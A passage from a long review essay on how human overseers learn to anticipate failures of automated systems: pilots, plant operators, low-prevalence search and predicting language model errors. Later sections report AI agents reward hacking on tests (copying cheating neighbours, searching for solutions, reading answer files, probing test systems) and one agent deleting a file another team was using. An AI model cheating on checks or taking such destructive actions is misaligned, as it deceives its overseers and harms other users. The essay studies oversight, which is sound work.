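| As the aircraft neared its target altitude, the pilot set a lower one, but it kept climbing | The automation was already capturing the first altitude and did not respond to the new one | 49% |
| The pilot selected a turn just after takeoff, but the aircraft flew straight ahead | The autopilot does not allow turns below a certain height | 48% |
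| The pilot entered a new runway, but the aircraft stayed on its old heading | The change left a gap in the stored flight plan | 29% |
| The aircraft missed altitude restrictions on a programmed descent | Whether it could meet them depended on its position, height and speed, in a calculation pilots cannot see | 21% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but those figures match the numbers of pilots in its results, not the percentages. The scoring was also fairly generous, since an answer was acceptable if it named an accurate cause, even if the pilot did not say how that cause produced the behavior.

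Pilots did best on the event that most resembles flying by hand, overshooting the course, which also happens when a human pilot turns too late. They did worst when the answer depended on how the flight computer stores and uses data. Captains had an average of 9,435 hours in automated aircraft and first officers 2,080, but performance was unrelated to rank, flying hours or where pilots had learned about automation. Captains nevertheless rated the flight computer as more predictable and easier to understand than first officers did.

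A pilot may be good at explaining surprises but bad at predicting them, or the reverse. The questionnaire told pilots the outcome, so a pilot who explained it correctly might not have predicted it. A pilot who could not explain the runway event might still have learned to check the heading after every late runway change. Mauro and colleagues tested only explanations, and Hutchins and Holder did not score predictions, so the two studies can't show how often a pilot has one ability without the other.

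Mauro and colleagues note that the problem in the runway event does not arise if the pilot makes the runway change before reaching a point that both approaches share. A pilot who has learned only that runway changes cause trouble will be ready for the bad cases but will raise false alarms about the harmless ones, which a pilot who knows the rule can recognize.

### Training pilots to look ahead

Airlines have no formal training in anticipation, according to *Scenario-Based Task Design for Airline Pilot Anticipatory Behaviors*, a paper from a NASA-backed project that is trying to develop it. The researchers want pilots to monitor actively, which means repeatedly asking what they need to know next, comparing what they find with what they expected, and deciding whether to act.

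*The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* (Billman, Mumaw and colleagues, 2021) tested a one-hour lesson on 19 first officers. Each flew two simulated descents before the lesson and two after, alongside a captain who was secretly working for the researchers. The captain made scripted mistakes, such as selecting the wrong mode, and air traffic control added complications. The average score for handling these problems rose from 2.80 to 3.23 out of 4, with 13 pilots improving and 5 getting worse.

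No comparison group flew twice without the lesson, so practice may explain some or all of the gain. The pilots had also learned during the lesson that the study was about monitoring, and they had seen the captain make several odd mistakes. When they resolved a problem, they took about as long after the lesson (97 seconds on average) as before it (103 seconds). The lesson may have helped them catch more problems, but there is no sign that they caught them sooner.

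In a later study of an online version, *Initial Measures Show Web-Delivered Learning Module Improves Pilots' Monitoring & Anticipation*, Billman, Corry and colleagues (2025) gave 38 airline pilots a multiple-choice test before the tutorial and another at least two days after it. Average scores rose from 53.9% to 80.0%, and all but one of the pilots improved. The largest gain was 33.7 percentage points on the tutorial's core concepts, which pilots were unlikely to have met before, compared with 21.2 points on questions about managing height and speed during a descent. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from learning new vocabulary. The test also gave pilots the issue and the possible answers, but in a real descent they would have to think of the question themselves. This study had no comparison group either, and the researchers had not yet tested whether the gains carry over to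 a simulator.

Mohrmann and Field (2026), in *Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck*, found that a different training program led pilots to do more to manage contingencies. Several behaviors, including spending more time managing uncertainties, also seemed to go with better performance, but those links were no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

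## Does living through failures teach plant operators to expect them?

The pilots in the training studies learned about monitoring from a lesson. Process control researchers have tried a more direct method, letting people practice with an automated aid that sometimes fails. This practice makes people check the aid more, but mainly for the kind of failure they have already experienced.

### A life-support system with an unreliable aid

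Much of this work uses AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system keeps the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature within target ranges until a part fails, such as when a valve leaks or a sensor gives false readings. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and lists the steps for dealing with it. The operator orders a repair, which takes a minute and works only if the diagnosis was right.

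Operators can compare the aid's diagnosis with the system's readings, but this takes effort. Each tank level, flow rate or graph stays hidden until operators click on it, and disappears after 10 seconds. Operators also have to log one reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

The aid can fail by raising no alarm when something breaks, or by raising an alarm and naming the wrong fault. Operators make what psychologists call an omission error when they overlook a problem because the automation did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow its wrong advice. Psychologists link these errors to complacency, or checking an automated system too little, and to automation bias, or letting its advice replace checking the evidence oneself.

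The aid gives no signal when it fails in either way, and operators in these experiments cannot know in advance which faults it will get wrong. They can find out from the readings that it has failed, but only afterwards. At most, they can anticipate how often it fails, for example that it misses about one fault in five.

### Training with missed alarms

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 engineering students and analyzed the results of 23. They warned all the students that a diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. Half then practiced with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter's feedback made sure they knew about both misses. The other half practiced with an aid that caught all ten. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and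 thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| What the researchers measured | Students who had practiced with misses | Students who had only a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Readings requested per minute while no alarm was on | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |
| Share of relevant readings viewed before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
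| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three in four | About three in four |

Practice with misses made a large difference to the first missed fault in the test but almost none to the second. The warned students seem to have learned about as much from a single miss during the test as the others had from two misses in training. The percentages for missed faults are rough because each is based on only about ten people.

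The practice had no detectable effect on how students treated the aid's diagnoses. Every student had been through at least two missed alarms before the aid misdiagnosed the fourteenth fault, though not all had noticed them in time. Even so, 74% ordered the wrong repair. Those who caught the mistake had already been checking more thoroughly, viewing 89% of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed the wrong diagnosis.

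With 23 students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on how they checked diagnoses. But Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory that found the reverse pattern. People who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look at the readings more often while no alarm was on.

Another experiment compared the two kinds of practice directly. Forty-five people each trained for three and a half hours with an aid that was fully reliable, misdiagnosed faults or missed them. A week later, they all faced both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. Those whose aid had missed faults in training showed very high automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did.

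In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, practice with missed alarms left students vulnerable to wrong diagnoses later. This isn't surprising, because every diagnosis they saw in training was correct, which gave them good evidence for trusting the next one. Bahner and colleagues regard learning about specific parts of an aid as desirable, because operators should trust the reliable parts more than the unreliable ones.

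Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every automated function. Trainers therefore need to know how the automation can fail. Skraaning and Jamieson have proposed classifying automation errors by their visible symptoms, partly to help people design training scenarios. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a complementary classification. Such classifications help with failures that somebody has already thought of, but operators must also deal with failures that nobody foresaw.

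The difference may have come from knowing how often the aid failed rather than from living through the failures. Students who saw the aid miss two faults out of ten had learned roughly how often it failed, while students who heard a vague warning and then saw ten faults handled correctly had reason to think that failures were rare. No group in the experiment practiced with a reliable aid after being told to expect it to miss about one fault in five. If such a group had checked as much as the students who saw the misses, a sentence in the instructions could have replaced the practice.

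### What one wrong diagnosis teaches

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) looked more closely at wrong diagnoses. In the first experiment, 42 students worked with an aid that diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, although the researchers had explicitly told them to check. Of 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so most of the 18 students who followed the aid could probably have found the right answer if it had not given them a wrong one.

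The second experiment tested whether an earlier failure makes people less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Only 2 of the 44 students who had seen the earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference, though with 11 errors in total the experiment could not have detected a modest one.

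The early failure affected students' behavior for longer than it affected their stated trust in the aid. Among those who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, trust dropped sharply after the early failure and then slowly recovered, but their checking did not decline as trust returned. They viewed 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for students who had not met an early failure. Stated trust is therefore a poor guide to how ready a person is for a failure. However, the session lasted only about two hours, and Manzey and colleagues note that in real workplaces such effects develop over months and years.

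Checking the right readings did not always help. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the second experiment, 6 had skipped some of the necessary readings and 5 had viewed them all. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked those five what they had seen, four could not recall it correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it was much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The Volvo drivers similarly watched the obstacle until they hit it, but they had wrongly predicted what the car would do, whereas these students seem not to have taken in the evidence.

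None of these experiments asked people to forecast whether the aid would get the next fault right. The researchers recorded which readings people looked at and which errors they made. A student who checked everything because she expected a failure would look the same in these records as one who was just following instructions. Manzey and colleagues came closest by asking students to estimate the aid's reliability before each half-hour block. They could have compared these forecasts of the base rate with the aid's actual record, but they reported only the trust ratings.

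### Why more practice may not be enough

Parasuraman and Manzey, who reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), were less hopeful about training. They concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

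This seems to conflict with the second experiment, in which one early failure cut the share of students who followed a wrong diagnosis from about 20% to under 5%. Part of the explanation is that the early failure made the error less common but didn't eliminate it, since two students still made it. The kind of practice also matters. Another thousand hours with an aid that works mostly gives an operator evidence that checking is unnecessary, whereas the students who improved had recently experienced the relevant failure.

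The review also finds that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automation for a person's attention. The students in AutoCAMS had to log readings and click on icons while they checked the aid. If competing work is a large part of the problem, giving overseers fewer other tasks may help where more training does not.

### How operators watch a real plant

The students had a few hours of practice, while operators of real plants have years of it and know what the plant normally does at each stage of a job. In *Finishing the Interface Design*, Roth describes a study she did with Mumaw, Vicente and Burns at two Canadian nuclear power plants. They observed and interviewed operators during normal operation, when many people assume the job is mainly to stay alert until something happens. One control room was older, with almost entirely hard-wired analog instruments, and the other had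 somewhat more computer technology.

In both plants, the researchers found that monitoring was more like solving a problem than keeping watch. Operators found ways to remove meaningless changes from their displays, make important information stand out, and get information from the equipment that its designers had not meant it to give. For example, an operator who expects a tank to be full by noon might set an alarm just below the full mark as a reminder, although the designers meant the alarm to signal a fault.

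Roth calls this monitoring knowledge-driven, because what operators know about the plant determines where they look. They have to anticipate, because they need some idea of what should happen next to decide which changes are meaningless or which reading will soon matter. This may also be why Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention applies less to them.

The same research program later studied a plant with more automation and more computer displays. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* reports about 88 hours of observation of 11 operators, roughly one working day each. It describes operators actively keeping their workload within what they could handle, and suggests that computer-based control rooms require them to know more about the interface.

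An operator who skips a reading to manage his workload can look just like a complacent one. The difference is whether he has good reason to expect the reading to be normal. Similarly, students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment looked at fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential for checking a diagnosis, yet still viewed about 94% of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues consider this an efficient strategy, but a count of how often the students checked would have made it look like growing carelessness.

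The field studies show that skilled operators organize their work around expectations, but not how often those expectations are right. The researchers recorded the operators' strategies but did not score their predictions, and a few days of normal operation would contain few serious failures to predict. Some of the strategies could make a failure harder to see, because an operator who filters out changes that are usually meaningless will also filter out the rare one that matters.

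Operators may acquire some of this knowledge by controlling the process themselves, as Bainbridge argued. Kessel and Wickens (1982) tested a version of this idea in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills Between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*. Participants either steered a simple simulated system by hand or watched an autopilot steer it, and had to report sudden changes in how the system responded. People who had practiced steering were later better at detecting these changes while watching than people who had only watched. Feeling the changes through the controls can't fully explain this advantage, because they were no longer holding the controls. But the experiment measured detection of changes that had already happened, so it doesn't show whether people who have run a system by hand are better at foreseeing its failures.

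## When does experience produce warning intuitions that can be trusted?

Experienced people often feel that something is about to go wrong. Only some of these feelings come from skill, and the person who has them usually can't tell which. Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists with opposing views of intuition, tried to work out when to believe them. Klein had studied fire commanders who noticed signs that a burning building was likely to collapse, while Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition.

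Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. A cue in the situation matches a pattern in memory, though the person often cannot name the cue. For example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could pick out infants with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Researchers went through specific cases with them and identified the cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

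Trustworthy warning intuitions require cues that are reliably related to what happens next, and prolonged practice with rapid, clear feedback. The cues don't have to make the outcome certain. Poker players, for example, can learn which bets are good even though good bets often lose.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has the skill. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt certain. Skill can also be narrower than it looks. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Similarly, an overseer who can tell when an agent will get a database change wrong may not be able to tell when its legal research will go wrong.

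### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if feedback is plentiful and accurate, and "wicked" if it is missing or misleading. His best-known example is an early 20th-century doctor who could apparently tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he was predicting.

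In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) call a learning environment wicked when the cases people learn from don't match the cases they later judge. Their example is a manager who selects job applicants by a test score, and each of the manager's problems has a counterpart in overseeing a language model.

| Mismatch | The hiring manager | The overseer |
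|---|---|---|
| Missing outcomes | Never sees how rejected applicants would have performed | Never sees how the tasks she stopped would have ended |
| A changed population | Does not know that the best applicants no longer apply | Does not know that the provider has replaced the model |
| Effects of the decision itself | Gives those hired special mentoring, which improves their performance | Interrupts an agent halfway through an edit, then takes the broken files as proof that it was failing |

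### Are there cues to learn?

At least some failures of language models have strong cues. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check, among agents that could see one another's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An overseer who flagged every agent next to a cheater would have been right nearly half the time, far above the base rate.

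But the background rate depended heavily on the circumstances. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. The experiments also used tasks on which cheating was possible and easy to identify. In ordinary work, an overseer would have to discover the cue herself, from far fewer examples than the 20,111 agents in these experiments.

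### How long an overseer waits for a failure

Suppose a model fails on 1 task in 200 and an overseer reviews 40 tasks a day. She will see a failure about every 5 working days, or roughly 50 times a year. But failures have different causes, so she will get less practice with each kind. If one failure pattern accounts for a tenth of them, she will see it about once every ten weeks.

That is an average, and the actual wait can vary widely when failures are this rare. She has a 37% chance of going 50 working days without seeing the pattern, and would need about 150 working days to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. Seeing five examples would take about a year on average, and by then the provider may well have replaced the model. If she recognizes only half of the failures she encounters, all these waits double.

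She also has to learn what distinguishes the bad cases. Suppose the pattern involves tasks that mention both a test database and a live one, as 20 of her 2,000 tasks over those ten weeks do. One of the 20 fails, a rate of 5%, compared with about 0.45% for the rest. Failure is eleven times as likely when the cue is present, but few people would notice the connection after seeing 19 such tasks go well and one go badly.

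Kahneman and Klein discuss the similar case of loan officers trying to identify the few borrowers who will default. They argue that algorithms should replace human judgment there, because statistical analysis is better at finding weak cues and uses them consistently. The same reasoning favors pooling the records of many overseers. Fifty people who each review 40 tasks a day will together meet the pattern about once a day, so their employer could discover it within weeks, though none of them would discover it alone.

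Some cues take much less practice to learn. Kahneman and Klein point out that a child doesn't need thousands of examples to tell dogs from cats, while a chess master may need 10,000 hours of play. An overseer might therefore learn an obvious warning sign from a single bad experience. In the process-control experiments, a single wrong diagnosis made students less likely to follow a later one, but they learned only to check diagnoses in general, not how to tell which ones to doubt.

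### People miss what they rarely see

Rarity also makes cues in plain view easier to miss. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images for a target miss it more often when few of the images contain one. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015) note in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation* that searchers also decide more quickly that nothing is there. Later experiments raised miss rates from 10% to 30 or 40% just by making targets rarer.

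*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from other items. Small studies tended to find larger effects, so the true figure may be lower, but the direction was very consistent. Radiologists and airport screeners did not reliably differ from novices.

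Some reluctance to act on a warning sign makes sense when failures are rare, because a larger share of the alarms will be false. That reluctance becomes a problem when a missed failure could lead to the loss of a customer database and a false alarm would waste only a few minutes.

Mind wandering may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people on searches in which either 10% or 50% of trials had a target, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. But mind wandering can't easily explain everything, because it should make people miss common and rare targets alike. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two kinds of target at once and still missed the rarer kind more often. An overseer who watches for several failure patterns may likewise be worst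 at noticing the least common one.

These studies test detection, since the target is already on the screen. The effect probably carries over to reading an agent's plan for signs of a coming failure, which is also a search for something rare, but the experiments didn't test that. Most of them used targets that appeared in 2 to 5% of trials. Very few used rates below 1%, the range that the overseer in the example faces.

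Feedback makes the effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after every trial whether they had been right. People learn from feedback what a target looks like, which helps them, but they also learn repeatedly that there is usually nothing to find. This explains the apparent conflict with Kahneman and Klein's advice. An overseer with perfect feedback could become very good at recognizing trouble and still hesitate to report it.

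### Planting failures on purpose

One remedy is to make targets more common. Airport security software can insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tell the screener whether they caught them. The screener sees far more weapons than passengers carry and gets immediate feedback on each inserted image.

Laboratory evidence for this approach is encouraging but limited. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped people find rare targets was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback into long stretches without feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

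More recently, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had participants search for a letter T among Ls and mixed in test trials with known targets. Participants missed fewer of the real targets. In a second experiment, participants searched for two different letters, and the benefit for each depended on how often that letter appeared in the test trials. Eye tracking suggested that the test trials steered participants' eyes toward the features of the letters they had been tested on, without making them search more thoroughly or become more willing to report a target.

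A company could do the same with language models by slipping transcripts of known failures into an overseer's queue. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that planting transcripts of database deletions would mostly help the overseer catch database deletions. Similarly, in process control, students who had trained on missed alarms still followed wrong diagnoses. The company would therefore need to plant every kind of failure it wants overseers to catch, but it would have no examples of the kinds it has not yet seen.

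Planted cases also have to look like real ones. If they come from an older model with a different writing style, overseers may learn to recognize them and check everything else less carefully.

### Successful interventions erase their own feedback

When an overseer stops a task, nobody sees whether it would have failed. In the earlier example, 10 of the 2,000 tasks would fail if left to run. If the overseer stops 8 of those 10 and a tenth of the other 1,990, she stops 207 tasks in all. She lets the remaining 1,793 run and sees two of them fail.

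In her experience, the agent fails about once in 900 tasks, but the true rate is once in 200. Neither of the two failures she saw gave her any reason for concern beforehand, so she learns nothing from them about the cues she relies on. She may decide that she has been too cautious and start letting more tasks through. Or she may assume that all 207 tasks she stopped would have failed, and become more confident in a judgment that was right about one time in 26.

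Hogarth and colleagues describe a related problem called the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever once hurt them and so never find out whether it has improved. An overseer who stops giving an agent database work after one disaster will keep believing that the agent can't do it safely, even if later versions of the model can.

With software, unlike a car or an aircraft, the overseer can let some of the tasks she stopped continue on a disposable copy of the system and see whether they fail. Because agents don't always do the same thing twice, a company would have to run each task several times and count the failures. It would also have to do this for many tasks, since on these numbers about 25 of every 26 would turn out fine.

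### Years of failures in an afternoon

The waiting times above assume that people learn only from live work, but they can also learn from recordings. An overseer who sees 50 failures a year in live work could study 50 recorded failures, mixed with 50 tasks that went well, in five hours if each recording takes three minutes. The outcome of each recording is already known, so feedback is immediate and can't be lost because someone intervened. Similarly, researchers built the nurses' cues into a program that teaches new nurses to recognize early infection.

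However, half of the tasks in that session fail, and people who expect the same rate in live work will raise far too many false alarms. Hogarth and colleagues recommend simulated experience, in which people watch the outcomes of a chance process one after another. In their experiments, people who did this gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. Overseers could learn the cues from recorded failures, then watch a simulated run of tasks at the true failure rate to learn how rarely the cues matter.

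Material for training overseers is getting easier to find. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, of which 622 involve destructive actions. The reports are unverified, and a language model sorted them into categories. They are also all complaints, so a training set would need examples of successful tasks from elsewhere. A company's own logs would be better because they contain both failures and successes.

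### Do the lessons survive a new model?

Replaying old failures is useful only if the next model fails in similar ways. The most direct test would be to give successive versions of one model the same tasks and check whether they fail on the same ones. Recent surveys have instead compared different models and found some kinds of failure in almost all of them. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks.

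*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 transcripts from 22 models and found that all but one of the models had cheated under ordinary instructions. The cheating took a few recurring forms, such as searching the internet for published solutions or reading answer files in the test system. If models from different developers cheat in the same ways, successive models from one developer probably do too.

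But the models' cheating changed with the instructions. When Kouremetis prohibited cheating and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test system. An overseer who had learned to look for suspicious searches would have been watching for the wrong behavior, even though the models were the same.

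Models differ much more in how often they fail than in how they fail. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal also describes a run in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

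At 40 runs a day, an overseer would see GPT-6.2 Astra cheat about once every three days and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 25 times a day. Gray Swan designed the scenarios to reveal cheating, so rates in everyday work are probably lower. Still, the gap is large enough that an overseer who changes models can't rely on her old sense of how often to expect cheating. Her knowledge of what to look for may last longer. She could check both by running each new model on a fixed set of tasks where earlier models failed, much as one Tesla owner tried every software update on the same stretches of road.

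## How well do people predict a language model's errors without training?

New users of a language model have to judge where it will fail before they have seen many of its failures. It is natural to assume, as with a person, that a model that can do something hard can also do something easier. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Dreyfuss and Raux that people judge how hard a task is for a language model by how hard it is for humans, even though human difficulty doesn't apply to models. This assumption misled people about models released between 2020 and 2024. The best models of late 2026 make far fewer mistakes, but they still sometimes fail at things almost anyone can do.

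### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Their "human generalization function" gives the probability a person assigns to the model answering the second question correctly, after seeing both questions and the model's answer to the first. The person makes this forecast before seeing the second answer, so it measures anticipation directly.

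In their survey, each respondent first estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right. The respondent then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests, on subjects including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. The researchers did not say which model had given the answers. They collected 18,972 of these judgments.

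For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. The researchers therefore used BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs more likely to change someone's mind. As a result, the data contain more revisions than a random sample would.

The revisions followed a pattern that BERT could learn from the survey. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that did not, the trained BERT distinguished them 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was correct. BERT also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). People learn little about a model's ability in chemistry when it gets a basic question about color right, but they start to doubt that ability when it gets the question wrong.

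A correct answer to one question is a reasonable sign that a person can answer a related one, but it can be badly misleading with a language model. Llama-2 70B, released in 2023, correctly calculated a quantity in an economics problem but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also worked out a soccer player's position after a series of swaps, but failed on an almost identical question. In both cases, respondents who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

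### Why a stronger model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues describe two hypothetical models. One can do only arithmetic, and the other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who tries the weaker model may realize it can only do arithmetic and use it for nothing else. A user who sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three subjects.

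Suppose there are 100 problems of each kind. The weaker model gets 100 out of 100 right, while the stronger one gets 200 out of 300 right. The stronger model gives 100 more right answers but also 100 wrong ones, so it is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

The researchers then tested eight real models from 2022 and 2023 on 500 sampled pairs of questions, using BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing each first answer. For each pair, they calculated

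score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model's second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and b is the estimated probability that a person would give to its being right. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. The number α sets how much the wrong answers count. A person with that weighting should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers scaled the totals to run from 0 to 1.

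With the 50% threshold, GPT-4 (2023) scored 0.569, the highest of the eight models. With the 99% threshold, it scored 0.379, the lowest, and the much weaker Alpaca 7B scored the highest, at 0.392. A likely reason is that GPT-4 got more of the first questions right, which made people more confident about the next question, even when GPT-4 went on to get it wrong.

The reversal is weak evidence, though, because 0.013 is a small gap for 500 pairs and BERT only estimated people's beliefs. The low scores for all the models are more important. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight is on wrong answers, so scores of 0.38 to 0.39 mean that people would have given the average wrong answer a roughly 60% chance of being right, whether the model was strong or weak.

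### Easy for people, hard for the model

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared how difficult people find questions with the errors made by 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about nearby cities, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting data. The researchers rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, using ordinary people's judgments of how likely the average person was to get it wrong.

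With few exceptions, the models got fewer questions right as the questions became harder for people, so human difficulty was a useful guide on average. But there was almost no level of difficulty below which the models stopped making mistakes. No LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on science questions of low to medium difficulty, but most of its improvement over GPT-3.5 was on medium and hard questions. Zhou and colleagues describe how a model that can add 50-digit numbers may fail on "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeed on "3913 + 92 =".

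An overseer who relies on a strong cue, such as task difficulty, can still miss most of a model's failures. Suppose a model fails on 40% of hard tasks and 5% of easy ones, and an overseer has 100 hard tasks and 900 easy ones. The model will fail on 40 hard tasks and 45 easy ones. Failure is eight times as likely on a hard task, but an overseer who checks only the hard tasks will miss 45 of the 85 failures.

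Zhou and colleagues also found that newer models had lost a useful warning sign. The earliest models often produced a non-answer when they could not do a task, but GPT-4 almost never did. When it failed, it usually gave a plausible wrong answer. The researchers had hoped that models would decline more often as questions got harder, but the models mostly did not.

A little experience with an AI system may not correct people's expectations of it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected a system's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also tended to overestimate the system's performance relative to their own.

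### Judging an answer that is already there

Detecting mistakes after a model has answered should be easier than forecasting them, because the person can examine the answer. Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether models' outputs were correct, and people often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could recognize as difficult. Both the models' errors and people's acceptance of them were rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where an answer is simple to verify.

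*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answer with the model's own confidence, measured as the probability it assigned internally to that answer. Users don't normally see this probability. GPT-3.5 (2022), PaLM 2 (2023) and GPT-4o mini (2024) answered multiple-choice exam questions or short trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

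People were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one in only about 59 to 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer in 75 to 78% of pairs. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, which probably raised the models' figures above what they would be in ordinary use. Even so, the models' internal confidence contained information about their errors that did not reach the reader. People were also too confident overall on the multiple-choice questions.

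In further experiments with 179 other people, longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers' estimates were more accurate when the researchers kept only the cases in which wording such as "I am not sure" matched the model's internal confidence. But readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve.

The participants' lack of subject knowledge probably explains much of this. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Someone who doesn't know any chemistry has little chance of spotting a chemical error in a fluent explanation. These results apply more to people working outside their own field than to experts working within theirs.

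They also suggest why people may not learn much from ordinary use. If a user accepts wrong answers as correct, her expectations of the model become less accurate with practice.

### What the best models still get wrong

The models in these experiments are now between two and six years old. Later in 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published dozens of examples of the same problems in o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, but the examples were anecdotal and those models are also out of date.

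The best evidence on current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 of them on 544 questions that most people can answer. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and in another, it has to list the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions.

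The five best models got 96 to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When one success within a few attempts was enough, they scored 100%, so they could do every kind of task in the test. But to pass a whole family, a model had to answer consistently across repeated attempts and all four versions, and by that standard the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4%. Some cheaper models were much less consistent, and one passed only 18.6% of the families.

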